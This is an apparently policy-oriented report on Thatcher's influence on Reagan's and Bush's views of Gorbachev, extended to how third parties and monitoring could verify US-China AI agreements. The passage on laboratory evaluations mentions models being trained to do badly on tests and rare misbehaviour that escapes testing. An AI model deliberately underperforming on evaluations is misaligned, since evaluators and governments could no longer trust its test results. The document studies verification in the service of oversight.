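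According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Matlock began drafting the speech in November 1983, after senior officials discussed the need to clarify American policy. Reagan wrote in his diary that they meant it to answer Soviet claims that Washington did not really want peace or fewer weapons. Matlock recalled that it impressed allied governments more than it did Moscow. Genscher's aides said he danced for joy as he read it, while the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as propaganda. Some Americans thought Reagan was only trying to win re-election.

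The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy had already changed by the time of this speech, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, write that the Soviet reaction to the Able Archer exercise shocked Reagan into giving it. They also describe a presidential directive of January 1983 that already listed negotiation as one of the three aims of American policy, so the reversal may have been less abrupt than Fischer's title suggests. Either way, Reagan did not need Thatcher's report on Gorbachev to persuade him to talk to the Soviet Union.

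However, Reagan could want to talk to Soviet leaders without trusting them. In the same speech he accused Moscow of violating existing agreements and said the United States could not simply assume the Soviets would keep new ones. Fischer's argument therefore weakens the claim that Thatcher turned Reagan towards dialogue, but it leaves open whether she affected his opinion of Gorbachev.

The timing of Reagan's first letter to Gorbachev is the best evidence that Thatcher helped to bring about a summit. Reagan invited Gorbachev to Washington at the "earliest convenient opportunity" in a letter dated 11 March 1985, the day Gorbachev became leader, which Bush took to Chernenko's funeral. That speed is consistent with Reagan having already heard good things about Gorbachev.

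But Reagan had also written personal letters to earlier Soviet leaders, hoping to build rapport, and complained to his wife that they kept "dying on me". Hunt and Reynolds give other reasons why he was ready to meet Gorbachev. Re-election had freed him politically, the White House thought the new missiles in Europe had strengthened its bargaining position, and Shultz was gaining control of Soviet policy. If the Politburo had chosen Romanov, Reagan might have sent him much the same invitation.

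Thatcher's praise did little for Gorbachev's first public initiative as leader. In April he announced a halt to the deployment of Soviet medium-range missiles and asked Washington to stop deploying its own. The White House rejected this at once because a freeze would have preserved a large Soviet lead. An unnamed official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan 'Disappointed' by Soviets but Is Still Hopeful* said the administration would give Gorbachev "the benefit of the doubt", since he might be trying to impress Kremlin hard-liners as well as Western Europeans, but thought the Soviets had not changed their attitude towards relations with the United States. The summit took place in November, eight months after the invitation.

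### How she helped Shultz

Thatcher's clearest effect on American policy came from the four points she and Reagan agreed on at Camp David. One committed the United States to negotiating before it deployed SDI. Shultz wrote that the statement gave him "some running room in Geneva", because his instructions would now have to reflect what the president had accepted. Weinberger and others at the Pentagon had argued that the United States should refuse to discuss SDI at all, but Shultz wrote that their argument "was bypassed".

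She achieved this by arguing about treaties and deterrence. She used Gorbachev's warnings to support her case, but it did not depend on his sincerity. If a dull and hostile Soviet visitor had come to Chequers that month instead, she would probably still have asked Reagan for the same four points. Shultz needed permission to talk about SDI, which did not require Reagan to trust Gorbachev either, and the Pentagon could not easily undo a public agreement with Britain's prime minister.

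Reagan's confidence in Thatcher gave her access that his staff would sometimes have denied her. According to *From Reykjavik to Fulton*, his advisers saw no compelling reason to let her visit Camp David in November 1986, and he overruled them. Cradock recorded that when she defended nuclear deterrence on that trip, Reagan "readily took her points". Cradock, quoted in The New York Review of Books, found this "a vast relief, but at the same time disturbing", because it suggested that Reagan had not thought very hard about his original position. If so, the next person to speak to him might change his mind just as easily.

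Thatcher's influence was limited when Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev himself. *From Reykjavik to Fulton* says that Gorbachev offered either London or Reykjavik for the October 1986 meeting, and that the Americans chose Reykjavik partly to keep some distance from her. Reagan promised to seek her counsel beforehand. She advised him that INF offered the best prospect of an agreement, and suggested that he reassure the Russians that the United States would not suddenly go beyond research on SDI. At the meeting, Reagan discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years and refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. The historian Richard Aldous has also questioned the legend of their partnership. His 2012 book on the two leaders, subtitled *The Difficult Relationship*, emphasises their disagreements.

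There is also little sign that Thatcher converted the sceptics. Brown mentions officials who considered Gorbachev an especially dangerous enemy because he was charming the Europeans. To them, a favourable report from London was further evidence of the danger. An endorsement can therefore harden the opinion of someone who thinks the rival is good at winning endorsements. Thatcher strengthened Shultz by influencing the president, who could overrule Weinberger without persuading him.

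### Allied words and Soviet deeds

Yarhi-Milo has studied what did change American opinions. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which she later developed into the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), draws on more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports. She compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. Two are that governments look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a war, or at military capabilities. The third, her own, is that attention is selective. On this account, leaders favour vivid, personal evidence, especially their own meetings, and interpret it through their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies favour what they are organised to measure, mostly weapons.

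The Americans of the late 1980s differed in roughly this way:

| Observer | When the judgment of Soviet intentions changed | Evidence that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | Gradually in 1987, decisively in 1988 | Soviet concessions and reforms, and his meetings with Gorbachev |
| Shultz | Gradually in 1987, decisively in 1988 | The same Soviet actions, and his dealings with Shevardnadze |
| Weinberger | Never | Gorbachev's commitment to communism |
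| Intelligence agencies | From mid-1989 | Soviet military strength |

According to Yarhi-Milo, Reagan continued to see Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987. In December 1985, a year after Camp David and a month after meeting Gorbachev in Geneva, he still thought Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. He began to reconsider when Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on INF, which required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States. In the spring of 1988, the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan persuaded Reagan and Shultz that Moscow had abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, its claimed right to keep communist governments in power by force. Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections, an independent judiciary and freedom of speech also impressed them.

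Reagan was also moved by gestures that were easy for Gorbachev to make. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and he noticed when some of them began to receive exit permits. He often cited his own impressions from their four summits. Matlock told Yarhi-Milo that once Reagan and Shultz started meeting Gorbachev, they relied on their "personal impressions and personal instincts". Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that Reagan "essentially ignored" intelligence reports that called Gorbachev's cooperative posture a ploy.

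Weinberger saw the same actions and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo suggests that he may have rejected evidence that contradicted his beliefs, and that he had much less personal contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz did. Since major concessions did not change his mind, Thatcher's good opinion of Gorbachev was unlikely to.

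Yarhi-Milo does not list allied advice among the causes of Reagan's change of mind. This counts against a large effect, but not conclusively, because she did not set out to test allied advice. Her theory allows it some influence, since a friend's account of a long argument over lunch is more vivid than an estimate of missile numbers, though less vivid than meeting Gorbachev in person. On this view, Thatcher's testimony would have mattered most between December 1984 and November 1985, before Reagan had formed his own impressions. His diary entry about Gorbachev's toughness dates from that period.

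A second chance to sway Reagan came in the spring of 1987, when he was starting to reconsider and Thatcher sent him her letter about twelve hours of talks in Moscow. In his memoirs, he recalled that his government could see in those months that something was changing in Moscow but could not tell what. Her letter may have helped him notice the change, but it evidently did not settle what the change was.

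Bayes' rule helps explain why an endorsement would have so little lasting effect. Suppose again that a president gives a rival a 0.2 chance of being sincere. An endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the earlier estimate for a strict judge with ordinary skill at detecting lies, raises this to 0.27. If the rival then makes a costly concession that a sincere leader would be five times as likely to make, the president's estimate rises to 0.65 if he has heard the endorsement and 0.56 if he has not. A second, independent concession of the same kind raises these estimates to 0.90 and 0.86. The ratio of five is invented, but with any similar figures, deeds soon make up most of the evidence.

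The best argument for Thatcher's importance is that, without her endorsement, a president might have refused to negotiate and so never seen the concessions. This would apply to a president who thought talking to Moscow was pointless, but Reagan had publicly rejected that view by January 1984. Her support may still have made it easier for him to keep talking when Weinberger objected, which is close to Brown's argument. That could be true even if her support did not lead Reagan to believe in Gorbachev any earlier.

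### Bush and the allies in 1989

Bush had heard Thatcher's judgment of Gorbachev from her directly. He talked with her over breakfast before she saw Reagan in December 1984, then joined the larger meeting at Camp David. Three months later he went to Moscow with Reagan's invitation to Gorbachev. As vice-president he favoured dialogue with Moscow, according to Wulzer. But when he became president in January 1989, he was cooler towards Gorbachev than Reagan had been.

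In February Bush ordered a strategic review. A "pause" in relations followed and lasted until the spring, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The administration also decided not to use Henry Kissinger, who had carried a letter from Bush to Gorbachev in January and offered to work out an understanding with Moscow over Eastern Europe. Wulzer thinks Bush partly wanted to distinguish himself from Reagan. He also says that James Baker, the new secretary of state, and Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, thought Soviet reform could not change the basic structure of international politics, even if it was genuine. Allied assurances that Gorbachev was sincere therefore did not answer their objection.

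Thatcher agreed with Bush about nuclear weapons more than she ever had with Reagan. *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* (The National Interest, 2014), an extract from James Graham Wilson's history of the period, reports that Bush and all his advisers regarded nuclear weapons as an indispensable deterrent. This agreement might have made her a persuasive adviser, but by 1989 her praise of Gorbachev was predictable, and Brown writes that she was never as close to Bush as she had been to Reagan.

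Gorbachev came to London in April. The day before his talks with Thatcher, Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, sent Powell a message saying that Bush wanted her to raise Central America and Namibia with Gorbachev. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation lists the message among her files. Bush was treating her as a useful messenger on regional conflicts, and nothing in the request suggested that he wanted her opinion of Gorbachev.

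Gorbachev wanted Thatcher to carry a message to Washington. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Negotiations between M.S. Gorbachev and Prime Minister of Great Britain* (1989), a Soviet record of 6 April, he complains that some people in the White House had begun to think the success of his reforms would not benefit the West. He said Baker had come back from Western Europe "on the verge of panic" at how ready it was to respond to Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher Hears Gorbachev Complaint*, he also feared that East-West relations would lose momentum unless Washington answered his disarmament proposals. His spokesman accused American officials of trying to sabotage the visit with exaggerated reports about Soviet bombers sold to Libya.

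Wulzer writes that Gorbachev remembered how Thatcher had helped him with Reagan and tried to use her again as an intermediary to Bush. But a week later Gorbachev told the Politburo that people in Europe and America thought she was overdoing her attempt to lead the West. He said that Bush and Kohl regarded her "with some scepticism", according to notes the Margaret Thatcher Foundation published as *Soviet Politburo* (1989). He still valued her, but he knew that her word counted for less in Washington than before. The Foundation suggests in *MT's private files for 1989* that Bush's coolness towards Gorbachev increased her potential value to Moscow. That gave the Americans another reason to discount her message.

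Mitterrand had a better start with Bush, who received him at his family home in Kennebunkport, Maine, on 20 May. In the *Text of Press Briefing by Secretary of State James Baker* (1989), Baker tells reporters that the two presidents had excellent talks, thought that the West had "seldom been in a stronger position", and discussed the coming NATO summit. The visit improved their relationship. When they met again in Paris on 13 July, Mitterrand recalled the warmth of Kennebunkport and said he respected Bush and had confidence in him, according to the White House record from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1989).

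Mitterrand had been less polite about Bush eight days earlier. In the *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and François Mitterrand* (1989), he tells Gorbachev that Bush has "a very big drawback", a lack of original thinking. The next day Gorbachev complained about Bush's call for Soviet troops to leave Poland and warned against behaving "like an elephant in a china shop". Mitterrand promised to raise this with Bush, according to the *Record of Concluding Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and François Mitterrand* (1989). A go-between can be frank with one side and polite to the other without misleading either about the facts, but Bush would have been wise to take Mitterrand's compliments as politeness.

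In Paris, Mitterrand told Bush that Gorbachev "detested the Chinese course and felt threatened by it", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War, China*. The Chinese army had crushed the protests in Beijing less than six weeks before. If Mitterrand meant the crackdown, his remark was useful evidence about whether Gorbachev would use force against protesters in Eastern Europe. That question mattered more to Bush that summer than whether Gorbachev was a sincere reformer.

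Gorbachev had told Kohl something similar in June, making it clear that Moscow would no longer interfere in the internal affairs of the Eastern European governments, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Kohl and Bush spoke on 23 June, about a week after Gorbachev left Bonn. On Poland, Bush acknowledged the strong emotions there but said it was important to act carefully and avoid "pouring money down a rat-hole". Kohl's access to Gorbachev had not made Bush any less careful about Polish reform.

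On 21 July, after visiting Poland, Hungary and France, Bush wrote to Gorbachev to propose an informal meeting, which took place at Malta in December. He explained that he had previously thought a summit must produce major agreements, but his thinking was changing. He wrote that this was perhaps because of his own visit to Poland and Hungary, or perhaps because of what he had heard about Gorbachev's visits to France and Germany.

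This is better evidence of allied influence than anything from the winter of 1984–85, because Bush himself named the allies' reports as a possible cause at the time. But he was writing to Gorbachev and had reason to compliment him on his travels. He mentioned his own journey first and did not claim to know which cause had mattered. He also proposed only a conversation to reduce misunderstandings, which did not require him to trust Gorbachev.

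By September Bush was asking Thatcher to vouch for him in Moscow. Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, published a Soviet record in which she tells Gorbachev that the West does not want to destabilise Eastern Europe or break up the Warsaw Pact. She says Bush sent her a telegram in Tokyo asking her to assure Gorbachev that the United States would do nothing to threaten Soviet security interests. "I am fulfilling his request," she adds. Bush evidently thought Gorbachev would believe her, or at least that hearing it from her would do no harm.

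Thatcher had less success when she wanted something from Bush. In the summer of 1991, after leaving office, she asked Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, to send Bush an emotional appeal to stop looking for excuses and help Gorbachev. Grachev writes that the G7 summit that July still disappointed Gorbachev.

### What Reagan and Bush can be compared on

The comparison suggests that praise from trusted allies is not enough to win over an American president. Bush had heard Thatcher praise Gorbachev in 1984 and had met Gorbachev himself. By 1989 the INF Treaty was in force and Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Bush still paused, and in the letter where he dropped his reluctance to hold a summit, he gave the allies only part of the credit for changing his mind.

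Bush's weaker response to Thatcher does not show that her testimony was useless to Reagan. Bush was less close to her, knew more about Gorbachev before he took office, and was asking whether Soviet reform would last and what it would do to Eastern Europe. Any of these differences could explain his response. Two presidents are also too few to separate the effect of allied advice from that of temperament, and nobody can know how Reagan would have treated Gorbachev without the lunch at Chequers. A letter or diary entry from early 1985 in which Reagan gave her report as his reason for inviting Gorbachev would be much stronger evidence of her influence than his later recollection.

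## What a third party could vouch for between the United States and China on AI

Reagan had been president for almost five years when he first met a Soviet leader, whereas Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither man needs an ally to tell him what the other is like. But their governments have given different accounts of what the two men agreed about artificial intelligence, and have announced no way to check whether either side is complying.

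### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in May. The following week Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". According to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, he was confirming earlier remarks by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary.

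*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held their first session by 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials had also announced plans for a line for discussing AI incidents. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

Each government then published a list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Neither passage specifies what counts as an incident, who has to report it or how soon. Xinhua's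 *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, so it does not support this claim. The choice of word matters little, but this is one American claim about what Xi agreed to that anyone can check against a Chinese text.

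Trump also spoke for Xi on AI limits. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI on 24 September, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and, "That is China's position also." The same day, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi was urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

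The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed, or mention any understanding about military decisions. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

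Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. These are three different rules. The broadest would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the narrowest would let a general approve an operation at the start and leave the rest to software.

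*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Bessent gave this account in an interview, and that more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account.

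One reason to believe Bessent is that Beijing confirmed what he had said about the dialogue in May. Chinese statements also leave things out for other reasons. After the May summit, the White House listed rare earths, a group of metals that industry needs, among the subjects covered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* points out that China's main diplomatic account did not name them.

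Some invented figures show how much the Chinese account's silence should count. Suppose an official who has heard Bessent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that Xi agreed. Suppose also that the Chinese account had a 0.4 chance of omitting an agreement if Xi made one, and was certain to mention none if he didn't. The official's estimate should then fall to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.20), or about 0.62. On these figures, Xi probably agreed to something, but the official still would not know which of Bessent's three versions he agreed to.

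A witness whom both governments trusted, and who had heard the conversation, could have settled that. The task would have been easier than Thatcher's in 1984, because the witness would only have had to report what Xi said. A written sentence agreed by both sides could also have settled it, but a witness would have been more useful in explaining why the Chinese account left the agreement out. Perhaps Chinese commanders objected, or Xi had only made a general remark that Bessent overstated.

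Even a clear yes from Xi would have been little evidence of his sincerity. Few generals want software to start a war without their approval, so either government could accept the principle and change nothing.

### A leader's intention to keep a limit

Suppose the two governments agreed to something more demanding, such as a limit on the computing power used to train any one AI model. An outsider with access to a leader could observe whether he had told his country's companies about the limit and what he had given up to accept it. Technical monitoring could show whether his country was staying under the limit.

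A third party could usefully start by counting chips. Bessent said the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. In training, chips lose much of that speed waiting for data. At 30 per cent of full speed, 10,000 of them perform 3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and need about 386 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 need about 39 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they have been running can therefore work out which training runs would have been too large for them, without reading the owner's code.

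Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training produced those weights. They would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

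In their 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies still had to be built and tested against determined cheats.

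Inspectors would also have to count chips outside China, because Chinese customers can rent computing power in overseas data centres. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in these data centres, AsiaOne reports.

None of this monitoring would reveal whether the leader meant to keep the limit once he thought he was falling behind. A government could obey the limit for two years while preparing to break it in the third. Predicting whether it would do so requires judging the leader and the pressures on him.

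### A government's control over companies and soldiers

A sincere leader may still be unable to deliver, as Gorbachev's doubters pointed out. Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. But an attacker can use a Chinese company's model without Beijing directing him or knowing who he is. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which anyone can download. Chinese officials can't recall copies people have already downloaded, even if they sincerely promise to prevent misuse.

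Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubt. Companies own the leading American models, and a president who opposes regulation may have little legal power to make them stop anything. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but in November he played them down, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Beijing could reasonably wonder whose word to rely on, and whether the next president would honour it.

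An outsider could judge how much control a government has over its AI companies by watching what happens when the two want different things. A record of blocking profitable releases, or of punishing companies for hiding dangerous ones, is better evidence of control than any statute. Chip monitoring would also help, because it would work the same way whether the chips were in a ministry's building or a private firm's.

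Armies are harder to check. An inspector might examine a targeting system and find that an officer has to approve each strike. But the inspector could not tell whether the officer thought about the targets or approved everything the software proposed, and the army could remove the approval step with an update after the inspection. Nobody watching from outside can distinguish a strike ordered by a person from one ordered by a machine. Chip and data-centre monitoring therefore could not verify the only specific limit that Trump and Xi reportedly discussed.

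Someone who knew the officers might still learn something useful, such as whether their superiors punish them for overruling the machine. This would be closer to the work of a good military attaché than to Thatcher's assessment of Gorbachev over lunch.

### A laboratory's account of its models

When an AI laboratory reports that its new model is safe to release, outsiders can test the released version and talk to the staff. Evaluators with better access can test the model on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how often it succeeds.

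A success proves that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have given poor instructions or the laboratory may have trained the model to do badly on tests. Tests also cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves properly in all of 1,000 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time in those conditions. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 cases of misbehaviour daily.

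The evaluators also need to know that they tested the right model. A laboratory can give them a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash, so inspectors can compare the tested model's hash with that of the model in use. This works only for models the laboratory has disclosed, so it would not expose a more capable one kept for internal use.

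The rest is largely a judgment about the people. An outsider might assess whether a laboratory's staff looked hard for dangers, whether they could report them without damaging their careers, and whether managers listened. Two honest evaluators with the same test results could also disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

### The completeness of an incident report

Each government will decide what to report through the new incident channel. In the worst case, one country's AI system attacks the other's hospitals or power grid, and the first country's government calls to say that it did not order the attack. It would say this whether or not it was true.

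Records could make the denial more believable. A company can log its AI system's actions, with each entry containing a hash of the one before, so that deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. Investigators who trusted the log could see what instructions the system had received. They could use the chain to check that nobody had tampered with the recorded events, but not that the company had recorded everything.

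Outsiders can also estimate how many incidents a government has left out, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a government reports 30 incidents in a year and independent researchers find 20, of which 12 are on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the government's 30, or 40 per cent. If they found the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 50, of which the two lists together contain only 38. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If both tend to miss the same incidents, such as those inside secret military programmes, the true total is higher than the estimate.

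A gap in the reports doesn't prove bad faith. A company may have kept an incident from its own government, or officials may have disagreed about whether it was serious enough to mention. A third party with contacts on both sides could ask which explanation was right, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Differences from 1984

Thatcher could learn a good deal about Soviet policy by questioning Gorbachev, because he would soon lead a state that owned all its missile factories. No single conversation could reveal as much about a country's plans for AI. Xi may be sincere about human control while a company in Hangzhou or a military research institute pursues something else, and the same is true of Trump and the laboratories in California, so an endorser would have to specify whom she was vouching for.

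Her endorsement would also go out of date sooner than Thatcher's. Thatcher judged Gorbachev's openness to argument, which was much the same in 1987 as in 1984, whereas a favourable report on an AI model may be worth little once its developer releases the next version. Numerical limits on computing also go out of date. If researchers find ways to get the same ability from a third as much computing each year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth as much, and the original limit may no longer keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

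Missiles were also easier to count and destroy than AI models are. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors couldn't be sure that a model had been destroyed, because its owner might have kept a copy on a few disks.

The most awkward difference is that giving outsiders access to an AI system could expose its secrets. Gorbachev could argue with Thatcher without giving away the design of a warhead, but an expert who can examine a model's weights can also steal them. A rival might even learn how to attack a model from a list of the tests it failed. A laboratory therefore has most reason to keep out the experts best able to judge it. Inspectors could run their tests on the laboratory's own machines and take away only the scores,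 but they would then have to trust the machines.

### Verification in place of endorsement

These difficulties may be a reason to rely on instruments instead of endorsers. Suppose a monitoring system reports no violation 95 per cent of the time when a rival is complying and 10 per cent of the time when it is cheating. A president who thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the rival is complying should raise his estimate to 0.70 after a clean report. In the earlier example, the endorsement of a hawk with ordinary skill at spotting lies raised a president's estimate of sincerity only from 0.2 to 0.27. The system's designers can also publish how it works and let both sides try to fool it, whereas a prime minister's intuition can't be inspected or tested in this way.

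The figures are invented, and they make monitoring look slightly more informative than it is, because a second clean report from the same buildings adds almost nothing if the rival is cheating in a building that nobody has found. But good monitoring would still be better evidence of compliance than anyone's opinion, and if the two governments already had it, they would have little need for a third party to vouch for the other's sincerity.

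Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Before any inspector arrives, each government has to decide whether negotiating is worth the trouble and the exposure. An American official may suspect that China wants limits because it is behind, and Bessent thinks its chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A Chinese official may suspect that Washington wants inspections to find out what those chipmakers can do. No verification tool can resolve these suspicions, because they concern each government's reasons for proposing limits or inspections.

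This is a good reason to consult people who know the other side, but talks don't have to wait for their endorsement. Reagan was willing to negotiate before he heard about Gorbachev from Thatcher, and the INF inspections followed three years later. A government that doubts its rival can also make a modest offer and see what happens, roughly as Genscher recommended. If China or the United States let foreign inspectors count the chips in one large data centre, the decision would itself be evidence of sincerity, because it would mean giving up some secrecy.

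A refusal would be harder to interpret, since an honest government with secrets to protect might refuse as firmly as one that was cheating. A third party who understood the government's reasons could help the other side judge which it was facing, and perhaps suggest an inspection that revealed less. Third parties could also vet monitoring devices, since neither government is likely to accept ones the other has built, for fear of what else they might transmit. Engineers from a country that both sides trusted could take a device apart, test it and report what they found, and either government could then check their work on another device from the same batch.

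## Who could vouch for China in Washington and for the United States in Beijing

No government today can vouch between Washington and Beijing as Thatcher did between Washington and Moscow. Britain comes closest, because American officials trust it and its experts test American AI models by agreement with the developers. But Britain can see little of what Chinese laboratories and ministries are doing, and Beijing has reason to doubt what an American ally tells it about the United States.

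Vouching for China in Washington and for the United States in Beijing probably requires different people. By Kydd's reasoning, Washington should listen to someone who would suffer if China exploited an agreement, and Beijing to someone who would suffer if the United States did. Few governments would suffer in both cases. A useful endorser needs access, competence, the recipient's trust, readiness to report bad news, and independence. Unless a source is named, the judgments of how well each candidate meets these five conditions are this report's own.

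### The case for middle powers

Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China that have influence in technology or diplomacy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the most relevant argument for using them as intermediaries. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model produces a particular answer, and governments and companies also keep information secret. Tran infers that trust has to come from institutions that audit and certify, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without fully understanding how a drug works. When the two powers cannot credibly check each other, Tran argues, a capable country with ties to both can "mediate, certify, and translate" between them.

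Tran studies three such countries. South Korea puts off choosing a side, while Singapore works with each power on particular subjects. India tries to change what the debate is about, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to bring development into discussions of AI. These are real forms of influence, but none of the three countries certifies one power's AI to the other. Tran calls the study an initial exploration.

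Asia Times compares Singapore's ambitions with the business of UL, an American company that tests other firms' products. Chinese electronics makers accept UL's tests because Amazon will not list their goods otherwise. A Chinese AI laboratory might accept Singapore's tests for the same reason if it wanted to sell a model abroad, but it would have no such reason to submit a model it was building for the army.

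Another proposal, in the NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, is modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries would pool money and equipment under a treaty and jointly oversee dangerous technologies. This would give middle powers more expertise but no access to anyone else's laboratories.

The main objection is that middle powers depend on the countries they would be judging. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports a UN panel's estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese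 dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a similar warning but concludes that these countries should build enough capacity to keep a choice, without cutting valuable ties or trying to match either power.

Washington has already shown how it might use this dependence. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reads as a sign that China wants to shape the rules. El-Taher (2026) reports in *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* that by August 2026 the United States was preparing to warn 35 countries that they could lose their place in American technology initiatives if they joined a China-led AI organisation. Many of these countries also need chips that Washington can refuse to export. China offers developing countries free models, training and help with infrastructure.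 An official in either capital who hears a favourable report from one of these countries will wonder what the other side offered or threatened to get it.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects to a more ambitious role for middle powers. He sees no way that the American government "lets any other country dictate what it does on AI". He credits the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with admitting that middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to get that much influence. Leicht is probably right that Washington would not let another country dictate its policy. It might tolerate a witness, which only has to inform, but a government that threatened sabotage could not expect either power to trust its word.

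Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic for different reasons. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that private firms hold the information about what models can do, the two powers' rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. They think global coordination may become possible only after a crisis. The firms' hold on information matters most for an endorser, because a friendly prime minister cannot report what a company has not shown her.

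### Britain and France

Britain has the best access to American AI labs of any foreign government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Anthropic had already restricted the model because of its hacking ability, so the finding wasn't unwelcome.

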